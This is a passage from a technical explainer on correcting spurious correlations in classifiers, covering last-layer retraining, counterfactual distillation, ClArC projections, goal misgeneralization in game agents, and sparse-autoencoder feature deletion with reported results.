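Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. As in the earlier skin-lesion task, only harmless lesions had coloured patches beside them in training. They added patches to pictures of cancers to create the missing group for refitting and testing.

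| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new last layer missed far fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. Part of this change is probably unrelated to patches, because harmless lesions outnumbered cancers by more than seven to one in training but not in the balanced set. That difference alone would have made the refitted network more likely to predict cancer.

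Le and colleagues argue that the refitted network is still susceptible to the patch. They mapped where in the image individual features responded and found some that followed only the lesion and others that followed only patches or edges. A few mixed features followed the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when one was present. The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of features but kept some of the mixed ones. This limits the method because a last layer can only scale a mixed feature up or down as a whole.

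The maps are weak evidence that the patch still affects the answers, because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can highlight a tag that a network does not use. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their own maps may be inaccurate. The accuracies do not show a simple remaining bias either. If the network still associated patches with harmless lesions, it should have missed more cancers with patches than without, but it missed fewer.

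One possible explanation is that every patch on a cancer was added artificially, while every patch on a harmless lesion was real. A network that could tell added patches from real ones could use the difference as a new shortcut, which the balanced set introduced. Before refitting, adding patches to cancers barely changed the network's accuracy on them, so the network may not have treated the added patches like real ones. Testing the same harmless lesions with and without an added patch would help show whether it did.

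The network might also have discarded useful information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore used features from every layer. They fitted a single layer to all the features on balanced data, kept the features with the largest weights and fitted the final classifier to those.

Worst-group accuracy was higher than with DFR on blond hair (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on a set of skin lesions (69.7% versus 67.3%), but lower on the birds (90.9% versus 92.8%). The gain on skin lesions is no larger than the typical variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from the deeper layers, so earlier layers seem to hold little that DFR misses on these tasks.

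### Generating the missing cases

Group DRO and DFR both need real examples from every group. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Sidney Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates examples instead. Like a counterfactual probe, it edits inputs, but a program searches for edits that change the model's prediction, so nobody has to name a suspected cue.

For each training picture, the program looks for a small change that flips the network's answer. An image generator trained on the same pictures keeps the result realistic. Without it, the program could flip the answer with faint noise that means nothing to a person. A teacher who knows the task, ideally a human expert, then decides which class the altered picture belongs to.

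Suppose a chest X-ray shows infected lungs and a token, and removing the token changes the network's answer to "no pneumonia". A radiologist, acting as the teacher, can see that the lungs are still infected, so the program adds the altered X-ray to the training set as an example of pneumonia without a token. If the teacher agrees that the class has changed, the program discards the altered X-ray, because such images mostly belong to groups that are already large. The network then trains further on the enlarged set.

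The process can be repeated, and the share of altered pictures on which the teacher agrees with the network measures progress. A network that relied only on the token would score close to zero, because most of the changes that flipped its answer would leave the lungs unchanged. Neither this measure nor the training needs group labels. According to Delzer and Bender, the method has worked even when the training data contained no exceptions.

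### A comparison with eight exceptions per group

Earlier tests of Group DRO and DFR often had hundreds of examples in each minority group. Delzer and Bender wanted to know how the methods perform when exceptions are scarce, as they often are in medicine. They used five sets of pictures:

| Set | What the network has to judge | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
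| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Whether a celebrity is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has begun to grow | Size of the follicle |

They cut each of the first four sets to 1,000 pictures, with 800 for training and 200 for validation, which was used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Each of these sets had a symmetric version, in which the cue matched the class in 98% of the pictures in each class, and an asymmetric version, in which the cue was split 98 to 2 in one class and evenly in the other. Every minority group therefore had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The follicle set kept its natural mix of 1,507 pictures, with 93 training pictures in its smallest group.

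The researchers trained one network on each version and applied every method to it. Before correction, most networks classified all their training pictures correctly, including the exceptions. On new pictures, the network for symmetric Squares had a worst-group accuracy of 1.8%, so it had memorised its exceptions without learning to judge the square.

The next table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. The methods P-ClArC and RR-ClArC act on the cue's direction in the network's internal representation.

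| Set | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
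| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine and the second highest on two. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it averaged 63.4% over the nine, against 60.5% for RR-ClArC, 48.4% for Group DRO, 35.8% for DFR and 22.3% with no correction. On asymmetric Camelyon17, its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, partly because judging whether an altered picture of tissue is realistic requires a pathologist.

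The comparison favours CFKD in one important way. Its teacher was another network, which the researchers had trained on balanced data for the same task. The teacher's labels gave CFKD information from data in which the cue was useless, and no other method had that information. The researchers argue that a human expert could do the same job. But the program made four altered versions of every training and validation picture, so an expert would have to judge about 4,000 pictures for a set of 1,000. Both researchers have co-written papers on CFKD, so a comparison by another group would carry more weight.

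DFR's developers advise refitting on pictures that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and refitted on 32 training pictures, eight from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. Group DRO had a similar problem, because the researchers applied it to finished networks instead of training with it from the start.

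The follicle results show how much this mattered. The balanced set had 372 pictures, the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly beforehand, and DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD. With about 150 test pictures, one or two of them could account for that gap.

### When nobody has labeled the groups

The scores for DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods depend on correct cue labels for every picture the method uses. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters attribution maps, but it produced usable labels for only five of the nine sets. The table shows the mean of the average group accuracies on those five.

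| Method | True group labels | Labels from clustered maps |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The mean with no correction was 63.7%, so DFR lost about two-thirds of its benefit. CFKD, which doesn't use group labels, had a mean of 85.0%. The problem is worse than these figures show because they leave out the four sets on which the clustering failed, including both versions of Blond.

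Even where the clustering worked, the rare cases were the hardest to find. On symmetric Smiling, the clustering put 30 pictures into one of the minority groups, and only 20% had the right cue label. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers usually had to draw the boundaries by hand on a plot of the maps. They knew which cue they were looking for, and a developer who didn't would probably do worse.

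### Choosing settings with two validation pictures

Every method has settings to choose, such as how long to train. Developers usually try several and keep the network with the best validation score. If the validation set has only two pictures from a minority group, that group can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, and one picture changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

The symmetric sets have two minority groups and therefore four such pictures. A network that gets half of all new exceptions right has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a developer tries 100 settings that are this mediocre, about six will get a perfect minority score by luck. A network that gets 90% of new exceptions right has a 34% chance of missing at least one of the four and scoring below them. Trying more settings makes the problem worse because it allows more lucky results.

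Delzer and Bender found that validation can lead to a worse version of a method than others available. For the follicles, they used validation to choose a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test pictures, but changing one setting would have raised the score to 81.1%. On symmetric Smiling with clustered labels, the chosen version of RR-ClArC scored 57.0%, while another among the top 20 did about as well as the version chosen with true labels, which scored 68.7%. DFR and Group DRO had fewer settings to choose from, so their results depended less on luck in the choice.

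On symmetric Squares, the clustered labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with the clustered labels and 79.6% with the true ones. If chance can produce a gap of seven points, many of the smaller differences between methods mean little. CFKD's 15-point lead on the same set is harder to attribute to chance.

If a developer has only ten exceptions per group, setting aside more of them for validation leaves fewer for training. This tradeoff did not arise in the earlier bird experiments because their large validation set contained many birds against the wrong background.

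### How much contrary data is enough

The video game CoinRun allows a cleaner test of how the number of exceptions matters, because a program generates its levels and researchers can make as many exceptions as they like. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents (networks that choose the moves) to play it. An agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

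When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin, so nothing in training had favoured the coin. An agent can touch the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it somewhat less often, which suggests that it had not ignored the coin completely.

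They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

The exceptions in Delzer and Bender's symmetric sets also made up 2% of the data, but after ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on new pictures was below 10% on three of the four sets and 38.2% on Blond. One likely reason is that 2% of 800 training pictures is only 16, few enough to memorise, whereas 2% of a stream of generated levels can include a great many different exceptions. A coin is also easier to learn to recognise than a cancer or a smile. The percentage alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer has enough contrary data.

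The exceptions also have to be different enough from the usual cases. In another game, an agent trained to find cheese in a maze learned to go to the upper right corner, because the cheese was always there. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and enlarged the region in steps. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

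This makes sense if an agent that heads for the corner still finds nearby cheese most of the time. Cheese on the far side of the maze is much stronger evidence against the rule. Similarly, a network would learn less from X-rays in which some tokens are slightly faded than from X-rays in which those tokens are missing.

### When a model has several shortcuts

Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but its other features still occur together. In a second version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape. Varying the location could not have prevented this, because the reward's colour and shape always appeared together in training.

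Different parts of one system can also learn different shortcuts. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another, the critic, that estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chose moves had learned to go right, and neither had learned to go to the coin.

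Correcting one shortcut can make another more influential. Suppose the X-rays have a second cue, the darkness of the film, which matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases, while the token still matches it in 98%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the diagnosis. A network that combines them correctly but gets no information from the lungs multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by 49 if the token indicates it and by 9 if the darkness does, so it follows the token whenever the two cues disagree.

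A developer then retrains the network on data in which the token is balanced. The token's factor falls to 1 and the factor for darkness stays at 9, so darkness now determines the output in every case. Accuracy on films whose darkness is misleading drops from 98% to zero.

| Films | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Token misleading | 0% | 90% |
| Darkness misleading | 98% | 0% |

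A developer who grouped the films only by token and diagnosis would see worst-group accuracy rise from zero to 90% and might conclude that the network had learned to read the lungs, even though it had learned nothing about them.

A real network could even give darkness more weight after retraining. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed that one strong cue slows the learning of everything else because it leaves little error to learn from. When the token stops being predictive, that error returns, and the network can learn darkness more easily than it can learn the lungs.

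Balancing both cues would prevent this, but each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, so the data quickly runs out. Among the 500 films with pneumonia, only about one would have both a misleading token and misleading darkness, so a fully balanced set would contain about eight films.

The developer would also have to know about both cues. Small data sets can contain cues that nobody planned. In one version of Delzer and Bender's Camelyon17 set, a black bar covered part of a few pictures, all of healthy tissue, and the clustering picked out the bar instead of the colour cast. In Blond, the clustering tended to group the pictures by background colour instead of gender. Balancing the intended cue would not have removed these others.

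CFKD should work better, since its search can change a different feature each time and the teacher rejects every change that doesn't alter the true class. Delzer and Bender expect it to correct several cues at once, but they tested each dataset for only one cue.

When several cues share a source, a developer can balance the source instead of each cue. Zech and colleagues gave both hospital systems the same pneumonia rate in training, so every sign of the hospital stopped predicting the label, without anyone having to list the signs. The network then did almost as well in Indiana as on new films from the original two systems.

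## Deleting the frequent cause from a model's internal representation

Retraining depends on cases in which the cue or the effect occurs without the other. A developer who has few such cases can instead edit the network's activations so that later layers can't use the cue.

### Projecting out a direction

Suppose the layer before the output represents each chest X-ray with two numbers. The first is 1 if the lungs are infected and −1 if they are clear. The second is 3 if the film shows a metal token and 0 if it doesn't. The output layer adds the two numbers to get the log-odds of pneumonia. A film with clear lungs and a token has activations (−1, 3), so the log-odds are 2 and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 88%.

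The token has its own direction in this space, v = (0, 1). Projection removes the part of the activations h that lies along v:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Here v has length 1, and h·v measures how far h extends along it. For this film h·v is 3, so the activations become (−1, 0) and the probability falls to 27%, the same as for a film with clear lungs and no token.

Delzer and Bender describe ClArC, a family of methods that use such directions. P-ClArC projects the cue's direction out of every input's activations. A-ClArC instead adds the cue's component to every input, so the cue's presence no longer distinguishes one input from another.

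Projection does more damage if the two directions overlap. Let the lungs have direction u = (1, 0) and the token v = (0.6, 0.8), and let the output layer have weights w = (1, 0.5). One unit along either direction then adds 1 to the log-odds. After projection, one unit along the lung direction adds only

$$w\cdot u-(u\cdot v)(w\cdot v)=1-0.6\times1=0.4$$

The film with clear lungs and a token now gets a pneumonia probability of 40% instead of 27%, because the network has lost 60% of its response to the lungs. The loss grows with the network's reliance on the token. If a unit along v had added 3 to the log-odds, the network's response to the lungs would be 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and infected lungs would lower the predicted probability of pneumonia.

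The information about the lungs is still there, since the remaining part of u has a length of 0.8. A new output layer could use it, but would have to amplify both it and any noise.

A poor estimate of the token's direction can create an overlap that the network doesn't have. One simple estimate is the difference between the average activations for films with a token and films without one. In the set of 1,000 films, about 490 of the 500 with a token also show infected lungs, so the difference also includes the lungs. In the original example, where the true directions are perpendicular, the difference is (1.92, 3). Projecting that direction out would cut the network's response to the lungs by about three-quarters.

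Comparing only films with the same diagnosis avoids this. But only about ten films show clear lungs and a token, so the developer would have to estimate the direction from very few exceptions.

### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the network to stop responding to the cue's direction. It adds a penalty to the usual loss ℓ:

$$L=\ell+\lambda\left(v\cdot\nabla_h f\right)^2$$

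This resembles the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it applies to a direction in the activations instead of marked pixels. The product v·∇ₕf is the rate at which the network's score f changes along the cue's direction, and λ again sets the penalty's strength.

In the example with overlapping directions, the gradient is w and the product w·v is 1. Fine-tuning can make this product zero by changing the weights from (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.75). A unit along the lung direction still adds 1 to the log-odds, so the network keeps its full response to the lungs. This may be one reason RR-ClArC had higher average scores than P-ClArC in Delzer and Bender's comparison. Both did better than Group DRO and DFR but worse than CFKD. However, the penalty doesn't help if the estimated direction is wrong, because the network will then learn not to use part of the evidence from the lungs.

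### Finding features that people can judge

The ClArC methods require a developer to know the cue and label examples that contain it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed SHIFT, a method that requires neither. A person inspects the features a classifier uses and decides which are irrelevant.

This would be hard to do with single neurons, the individual entries in a list of activations, because most respond to several unrelated things. SHIFT therefore uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of features:

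$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Each feature has a fixed direction v_i and a strength f_i(x), which is zero for most features on any given input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises this error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders at many points inside Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million weights. Each autoencoder had 64 features for every entry in the activation vector. The reconstruction errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

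SHIFT has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data and keeps the features with large effects.
2. A person inspects each of these features and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, the developer retrains the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

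A feature's effect is the change in the loss m when its strength is set to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x)$$

If switching a feature off raises the loss, the classifier was using it to get the answer right. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the program estimates the effects from gradients at ten points between zero and each feature's actual strength.

### The biographies experiment

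The researchers tested SHIFT on the task of telling professors from nurses using short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly and a retraining method would have had no exceptions to learn from.

The classifier was a single layer on top of Pythia-70M, whose weights stayed fixed. Using SHIFT, the researchers found 67 features that affected the classifier's output. For each one, they looked at the passages from general text that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed most when they turned it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to words such as "RN" and "nurse".

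The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is the share of answers that were "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% on this measure.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
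| Keyword comparison | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was about 99% accurate on male professors and female nurses, and about 25% accurate on female professors and male nurses. Switching off the features closed most of the gap between it and a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining then closed most of the remaining gap, even though gender still predicted every label in the retraining data. If gender had still been easy to detect in the remaining activations, the classifier would probably have started using it again.

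SHIFT relied on human judgement and used balanced data only to measure the results. Two of the comparison methods used the balanced set to find the neurons or features with the most effect on gender, an advantage that a practitioner would lack, but SHIFT still matched or beat both. The researchers also tried to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Other machine-learning researchers rated how interpretable the most influential units in this task were, giving features an average of 81.5 out of 100 and neurons 36.0.

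The keyword comparison also depends on human judgement, but it specifies the correct cause. The researchers chose 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and gave the classifier only the similarity between each biography's activations and those of each word.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the misleading cue in advance. The experiment doesn't fully test this, because they built the gender cue into the data and judged the features themselves. Someone who suspected nothing would at least see a list of features, many plainly about gender, but could still miss a cue that looks relevant to the task, such as chest tubes.

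### Larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which finds influential features by fitting a classifier directly to the features z of one layer:

$$\min_A\;\mathcal L(y,A^\top z)+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

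The first term is the classifier's loss on the labels y. The second penalises the absolute size of the weights A, which pushes most of them to zero, so a person needs to inspect only the features that keep large weights. As in SHIFT, people marked the features related to gender, and the program set them to zero. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
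| Original | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Keyword comparison | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.7% | 90.5% |

CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. On the larger model it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting features.

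Deletion alone worked much less well on Gemma-2-2B than on Pythia-70M. SHIFT reduced the classifier's match with gender to 51.6%, so leftover reliance on gender alone doesn't explain the low worst-group score. If the 51.6% means the same thing as in the original experiment, the classifier was right about 99% of the time on one of the two groups missing from training and 44% on the other. Deleting the gender features probably upset the balance between the two answers, so that the classifier favoured one profession for both men and women. Refitting the last layer easily corrects such a bias, which would explain the large gain from retraining.

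The keyword comparison improved the most with model size. On Gemma-2-9B it matched the best deletion method without requiring an autoencoder or any inspection of features. When a task's correct cause is easy to put into words, naming it may be simpler than finding and deleting every wrong cause.

### Features too rare for a general autoencoder

Deletion can only remove features that the autoencoder has learned. An autoencoder trained on general text may have no separate feature for something that seldom appears there. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, therefore specialised existing autoencoders by training them further on selected text. They retrieved passages similar to five biographies from Pythia's training text, about 8 million tokens, and used these for the further training.

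With these autoencoders, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy on the biographies rose from 76.0% to 88.5%, the 12.5-point gain the paper emphasises. When SHIFT was followed by retraining, the autoencoders raised accuracy by only half a point, from 89.0% to 89.5%. Retraining involves a single layer, so most developers would do it anyway.

Part of the 12.5-point gain may also come from a change in how the features were chosen, not just from the change of autoencoder. Muhamed and colleagues used the balanced set to choose which features to switch off and how many. But their scores for the general autoencoder are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. When Marks and colleagues chose features with balanced data, their worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

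Another of their experiments supports specialisation more strongly. They cut the general autoencoders to an eighth of their size, so that many features were missing. SHIFT then reached a worst-group accuracy of only 48.6%. Retraining the classifier raised this only to 57.1%, because it can't make up for an autoencoder that has no feature for the cue. With specialised training, the same small autoencoders gave 78.8% without retraining and 88.5% with it.

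### Replacing the person

Inspecting features takes time, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, gave the job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their aim was to compare autoencoders, which they scored by how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

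The three accuracies are the biased classifier's accuracy after deletion, its accuracy before deletion, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. By this measure, SHIFT's original result before retraining would score 0.86.

After the researchers adjusted the instructions, they measured how well Claude's ratings agreed with their own, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.44 on whether a feature related to gender and 0.58 on whether it related to profession. Claude tended to miss real connections. The program deletes features that seem unrelated to the profession, so these errors can remove part of the correct cause.

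They also tried choosing features by their effect on a classifier trained to predict gender. This is faster, but someone must already know the cue and have labels for it. Claude judged most of the features chosen this way to be interpretable.

The researchers also tested for side effects. They trained separate classifiers for several related categories, deleted the features most important to one, and checked whether the others stayed accurate. Newer autoencoder designs did better on this test and on the biographies. The researchers found no general rule for how many features to delete, and larger models needed more deletions before differences between autoencoders became clear.

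In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used labels for the cue, instead of judgement about features, to choose which features to switch off for an image classifier. They trained an autoencoder on the activations just before the output layer and measured how strongly each feature correlated with the cue's presence in a small set of labelled pictures. They then switched off the 1% of features with the highest correlations and left the classifier unchanged.

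The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled pictures from each of the four groups. The cue is again coloured patches in the skin-lesion task, and it is the background in the bird task.

| Task | Network | Uncorrected | Features off | New last layer (DFR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Birds | ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
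| Birds | AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

With 200 pictures per group, DFR outperformed deletion on both tasks with AlexNet and was within two points of deletion with ResNet50. Deletion is therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

The method also worked when all the labelled pictures came from one class. ResNet50 reached 74.3% using 50 pictures of harmless lesions, 25 with patches and 25 without. Every picture has the same diagnosis, so the method can't confuse the patch with the cancer. A hospital could collect such a set without finding the rare cancers that have patches beside them.

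### Why deletion is often incomplete

All these methods assume that the cue is separate enough from the correct cause for a developer to remove the cue alone. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) tests this assumption with a "neuron spurious score", which measures how much a neuron depends on a spurious feature. The study examined convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that the cue was only partly separated from other features, to a degree that varied with the architecture.

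Switching off a neuron that responds to both the token and the lungs also removes evidence about the lungs. DFR has a similar limitation because of the mixed features that Le and colleagues found. An autoencoder can help by splitting the neuron's activity among several features, but some of those features may still respond to both. In Ahsan and colleagues' tests on skin lesions, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points in ResNet50 and by 14 in AlexNet, but they didn't measure whether poorer separation caused the difference.

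The cue may also affect many layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data to measure how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean test images. Layers throughout the network contributed, with early layers mostly adding information about the cue and later layers mostly losing information about the correct cause. Each layer's share depended on the data and the architecture, so a layer that is good to edit in one network may be a poor choice in another.

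Deleting the frequent cause can't restore what the later layers have lost or never learned. The biographies were a favourable case because Pythia had learned about nurses and professors from general text before anyone trained the classifier.

Gender information may also leak through the autoencoder's error, which SHIFT adds back to the activations after switching features off. Nobody can inspect the error for this information. CircuitLasso avoids the problem by passing only the features to the classifier, but this discards any useful information in the error.

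### Whether deletion explains the cause to the model

In SHIFT, a person concludes that a biographer's use of "she" is not evidence that the subject is a nurse. This would make a reasonable explanation, but the person never states it to the model. The program only sets to zero the 55 numbers that the person chose, and it would do the same if the person's reason for choosing them were bad.

One could still call this explaining in a loose sense, because information about the task passes from a person to the model and changes how it handles new cases. It also meets two of the stricter conditions for removing an attribution, since the answers stop depending on gender and the change lasts as long as the edit stays in place. An edit has the advantage that the model doesn't have to understand it, whereas the model in Hase and Bansal's counting task received the relevant facts and failed to apply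 them.

For the same reason, the model can't apply the person's judgement elsewhere. Someone who understood why gender is irrelevant to this task could also disregard a hobby that happened to be common among nurses. They would still consider gender when diagnosing a disease that is more common in women. The edited classifier would keep using the hobby until someone deleted that feature too. If a developer reused the edited activations for diagnosis, they would lack the information about gender.

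This makes deletion better suited to cues that aren't causes than to real, common causes. For example, deleting a model's representation of colds would make it miss the colds that cause most coughs.
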